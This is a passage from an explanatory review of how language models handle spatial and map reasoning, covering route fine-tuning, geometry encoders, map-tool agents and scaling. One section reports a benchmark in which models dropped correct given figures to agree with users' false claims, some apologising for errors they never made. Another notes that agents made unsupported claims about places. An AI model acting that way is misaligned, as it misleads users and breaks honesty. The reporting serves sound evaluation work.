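This produced 23,000 routes on about 4,000 maps. The researchers fine-tuned two models on 20,000 of these routes, training them to write a route as a list of coordinates, each scaled from 0 to 1 across the map. They then tested the models on 96 real maps from MapBench, the test by Xing and colleagues.

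The error measure, dynamic time warping, compares the model's route $P$ with the correct route $Q$ even if they have different numbers of points:

$$\text{DTW}(P,Q) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} \lVert p_i - q_j \rVert$$

Here $\pi$ pairs the points of the two routes in order, and the formula uses the pairing with the smallest total distance. The scores below normalise this distance, and lower is better.

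| Method | Error before | Error after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.29 | 0.87 | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 1.29 | 1.13 | 88.3% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not fine-tuned | 1.19 | – | 90.6% | – |
| Colour-matching program | 0.79 | – | 73.4% | – |

"Success" means only that the model returned a route the researchers could score, even if it ran straight through a building. The error is therefore the more useful measure, and fine-tuning cut it by a third for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This training carried over from artificial maps to real ones, whereas the training on contour plots by Kawakatsu and colleagues hardly helped with other kinds of figure.

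The program in the last row was not trained. It finds the paths by their colour and computes the shortest route. Its error was lower than either fine-tuned model's, but it returned a route less often and may have failed on the hardest maps.

Panagopoulou and Goyal conclude that fine-grained spatial reasoning is "an acquired skill". Training on examples helped, but two-thirds of Gemini's error remained. In the fine-tuned model's 50 worst routes, the most common fault (26%) was a detour through buildings, fenced areas or other places where nobody can walk. More or better examples might reduce such errors. Two people inspected 200 of the generated routes and judged 18% to be of low quality. Google has since released 2 million examples, but its published results are for models trained on a smaller set.

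The answer format also mattered. The untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 1.01 when it gave each point as a change from the previous one, compared with 1.31 when it used ordinary scaled coordinates. Some of the original error may therefore have come from writing the route down.

Variety in the training examples can matter as much as their number. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) took a model already trained on simple maps and trained it on 1,000 more whose shortest routes use all four directions. Accuracy on larger maps rose from 17% to 55%. Varied training routes also helped in the taxi experiment by Vafa and colleagues. But in the 2026 study, the extra maps made the model worse at most of the original tests when the training format was different. Truong and colleagues also found that fine-tuning improved some geographic skills and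 harmed others.

### Giving the model shapes instead of coordinates

In *From Symbolic to Geometric*, Chu, Azarijoo and colleagues (2026) built the Spatial Language Model from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It takes geometry as a separate kind of input, much as a vision-language model takes pictures. An encoder called Geo2Vec turns each point, road or area into a list of 256 or 512 numbers that reflects its shape and location, and this list replaces the coordinates in the question. "How far is road 0 from building 1?" then contains one list for the road and one for the building, and no place names. The method resembles the spatial token in the Airbnb experiment, but it also covers roads and areas.

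The researchers fine-tuned the model on 30,000 questions whose answers look like lines of a program, such as "Distance(0, 1) =" followed by a number. To find the nearest of several places, the model writes one such line for each place and then compares the distances.

They tested it on areas, lengths, distances, nearest neighbours and topological relations such as containment, using shapes from Beijing, Los Angeles and the boundaries of US states and counties. The test shapes were not in the training data. The table shows average errors for lengths and distances and accuracy for the other two tasks. The first three columns are for Los Angeles.

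| Model | Road length, error | Point to road, error | Nearest road to a point | Relation between US boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, coordinates as text | 2,534 | 10,152 | 22% | 50% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 573 | 8,862 | 22% | 53% |
| ChatGPT 5.1, coordinates as text | 279 | 4,697 | 70% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, coordinates as text | 156 | 1,688 | 77% | 34% |
| Spatial Language Model | 204 | 883 | 84% | 87% |
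| Small network on the encoder's output | 39 | 544 | 95% | 97% |

The most informative comparison is between the Spatial Language Model and the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. Both started from the same model and trained on the same questions, but the Spatial Language Model received shapes while the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B received coordinates as text. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's distance error was ten times as large, and it chose the nearest road about as often as it would by guessing among four roads. Fine-tuning alone was evidently not enough, which supports the view that the text representation caused the weakness.

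The new input also accounts for some of the improvement, however. A small network that reads the encoder's output directly, without a language model, beat the Spatial Language Model on every task (last row of the table). The encoder had already put the geometry into a form from which a small network can extract the answer.

The prompts also required the models that received text to output only the answer, which left most of them little room to calculate. In the test by Truong and colleagues, GPT-5.1 could write out its working and almost never gave a bad distance between two points. A capable model can therefore use coordinates in text, at least for points, if it can do the arithmetic step by step.

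Calculating distances through written reasoning is slow. On distance questions, Qwen3-8B with written reasoning produced about 4,000 tokens and took 140 seconds on average, while the Spatial Language Model used 31 tokens and took 2 seconds. A version that called an external distance function took 22 seconds, but Chu and colleagues did not compare its accuracy.

A picture worked less well than the encoder's list. The researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model on the same questions, and it did about as badly as the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on distances and nearest neighbours. They suggest that a road or building takes up too little of an image for the model to place it precisely. The spatial token had a much smaller advantage over text in the Airbnb experiment, but that task required writing descriptions rather than measuring.

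### Handing the question to map software

A model connected to tools doesn't have to know where anything is or measure any distances. Choudhary and colleagues' system, Limo, uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. A question about the five supermarkets nearest to a school would go roughly like this:

1. The system gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs.
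2. The model calls the place-search tool with the school's name.
3. The tool finds the school in OpenStreetMap data and returns an identifier for it.
4. The model passes that identifier to the nearest-neighbour tool, along with the number five and the map's tag for supermarkets.
5. A database measures the distances and returns five names, and the model writes the answer.

The identifier saves the model from copying out long coordinates, where it could make a mistake.

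GPT-6 Luna's improvement from 3.1% to 99.3% with these tools depended on which tools it had. Choudhary and colleagues also tested the model with two other toolsets that used the same map data, and it scored 50.8% and 75.8%. One toolset had no routing tool, and the model got every route question wrong. The other had no tool for matching two sets of places, such as car repair shops and pubs within 200 metres of each other, and the model got every question of that kind wrong. Its attempts to combine the tools it had didn't fully make up for the missing ones.

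Most of the remaining mistakes with Limo were about which place or category the question meant. Twelve of the questions used nicknames or descriptions instead of official names. In two answers, the model chose the wrong Starbucks as the starting point, and the tool correctly measured the direction from there.

This kind of mistake is common in other systems. *Spatial-Agent* (2026) examined 68 wrong answers to MapEval questions from an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps). In 46% of them, the map service returned poor or incomplete data, and in 34%, the search returned a result that didn't match the request. In another 10%, the agent misidentified what the question was about. In the remaining 10%, it carried out every step correctly but chose the wrong answer.

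### Longer jobs and changing conditions

LimoBench covers one small city, and most of its questions need only a few operations. Professional work is harder. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 349 tasks from an online forum for people who work with geographic software. One task is to calculate what share of the land within 400 metres of each New York census tract is park. The agents had 128 tools, and the researchers checked that these were enough for every task. The best of six models completed 32.7% of the tasks.

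The marking is strict, and most models produced something close to the correct file. But the reference solutions average nearly 12 operations, each using the output of earlier ones. An agent that got each step right 91% of the time would complete about a third of such tasks correctly.

If one file records positions in degrees and another in metres, the software may return meaningless distances without warning. Pothuri and colleagues had experts mark in advance where a task contained a trap of this kind. Mismatched coordinate systems and faulty shapes hurt performance the most. The software does all the arithmetic in these tasks, so the failures come from the model choosing the wrong operations, settings or order.

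Agents also do badly when a request combines several conditions. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with tools for places, traffic, weather and events in six cities. One request was for a quiet vegetarian café that takes reservations and is within a ten-minute walk of Oxford Street. Even on basic tasks such as identifying or choosing a place, the best agent succeeded on its first try only 38.0% of the time. The agents often made unsupported claims about places.

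When traffic, closures or opening hours changed during a task, the agents' performance fell by at least 70% compared with the same tasks under fixed conditions. They often failed to check for new information. People might make the same mistake, but Zhou and colleagues report no human scores.

Tools largely remove errors of recall and measurement when the question is clear. They help much less with deciding what to look up or measure. Models averaged 54% on MultiGlobeQA when given both facts and code, which is further evidence of this.

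### When the user contradicts the correct facts

A model can also receive the right facts and then stop relying on them. In Perez's September 2026 benchmark, ordinary code calculated the area within walking distance of a point and counted its residents, buildings, shops and services. The prompt gave the model these figures with an instruction to treat them as the source of truth. The user asked two ordinary questions and then a third that contained a false claim.

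The figures for the Chicago site listed 119 places, none of them a supermarket or grocery store. In the third question, the user praised the area for having supermarkets within an easy walk. Llama 3.1 8B accepted this claim in eight of ten runs, although its first two answers had stated that there were no supermarkets. Gemma 3 12B read the figures correctly and then, in six of ten runs, apologised for a mistake it hadn't made.

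Each model could score up to 30 points for resisting the false claims, from ten runs at each of three sites:

| Models | Score out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 22.5–23 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 to 14 billion | 10–20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2, 1 to 8 billion | 2–6.5 |
| Gemma 3, 1 to 12 billion | 1–4 |

The models did worst when the user's claim sounded plausible. They earned 65% of the available points in Chicago but only 14% in Hanoi's Old Quarter, where the user said hardly anyone lives because it is a commercial and tourist area. According to the figures, the Old Quarter had about 40,500 residents per square kilometre, the highest density of the three sites. Many models called the population low or supported the claim by citing the prompt's general caution that commercial districts can have few residents.

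Written reasoning made the models 2.6 to 4.6 times slower and did not consistently make them less likely to give in to the user. This weakness is more a tendency to agree with the user than a spatial problem, since several of these models had just read the same figures correctly. The test covered only open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Gemma 4, the only 2026 model among them, did about six times as well as the Gemma 3 model of the same size, and the largest commercial models may do better still.

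### Whether scale alone is enough

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Beyond*, argue that vision-language models will not become good at spatial reasoning just by growing larger. They give several reasons:

- Captions rarely say where things are. In LAION-2B, a collection of about 2.3 billion captioned images, only 0.22% of captions contained common spatial prepositions used in a spatial sense.
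- Most models turn the grid of image patches into a single sequence, which disrupts the two-dimensional layout.
- Training usually rewards a model only for predicting the right text, and nothing in it directly rewards getting the layout right.

The paper concludes that progress needs new data, designs and training goals. But 0.22% of 2.3 billion captions is still about 5 million, and a larger model trained on more data would learn from more of them. The case study is also weak evidence about scale, because it shows two older models, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5, failing on simple mazes. Neither the caption count nor the case study shows what would happen if the same model were larger.

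Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, tested scale more directly. They trained pairs of models from scratch in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token). Both models in a pair had the same design and training text, including captions. One was also trained on the images, while the other received meaningless placeholders instead. They then gave both models 15 tests of spatial reasoning in text, such as following a route or working out where objects are from a description.

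| Training | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| With images | 15.4% | 44.3% |
| With placeholders | 15.1% | 39.9% |

Most of the improvement came without any images. This is evidence against the claim that spatial reasoning in text won't improve with scale, and against the stronger claim that a model can learn nothing about space from words. Images added another 4.4 points at the largest size, with the steadiest gains in locating objects, navigation and planning. But even the best model got fewer than half the answers right, and the tests did not include map reading, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

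Other studies scaled up training data designed for spatial tasks. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports that this raised open models above GPT-5 on some skills, such as imagining a scene from another viewpoint. *OpenSpatial* (2026) found that nearly all scores rose with model size and that more data also helped, but each further gain needed far more data than the last. These results partly support Zhang and colleagues, who called for special training data, among other things.

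The commercial models of 2026 are much better at spatial reasoning than those the paper discusses, but scale was not the only cause. GPT-5.5, for example, did well on Rodríguez Salgado's mazes only when it reasoned in writing. The companies don't disclose enough about their training to show how much of the progress came from scale and how much from new data or methods.

### Li's world models and map questions

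Fei-Fei Li proposes a bigger change than any of these, which is to replace or supplement language models with systems that represent three-dimensional space. Li also co-authored VSI-Bench, a 2024 video-based test that Zhang and colleagues discuss. Almost half of the errors analyzed occurred when models converted between the viewer's perspective and a layout independent of the viewer. The models also seemed to form separate layouts of small areas instead of one layout of the whole space, which resembles a lack of survey knowledge.

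VSI-Bench tested vision-language models, so its results support Li's diagnosis more than her remedy. It is unclear whether anyone has tested Marble, or another world model like those she proposes, on questions about maps. Marble generates scenes, so someone would first have to adapt it to answer questions about a map.
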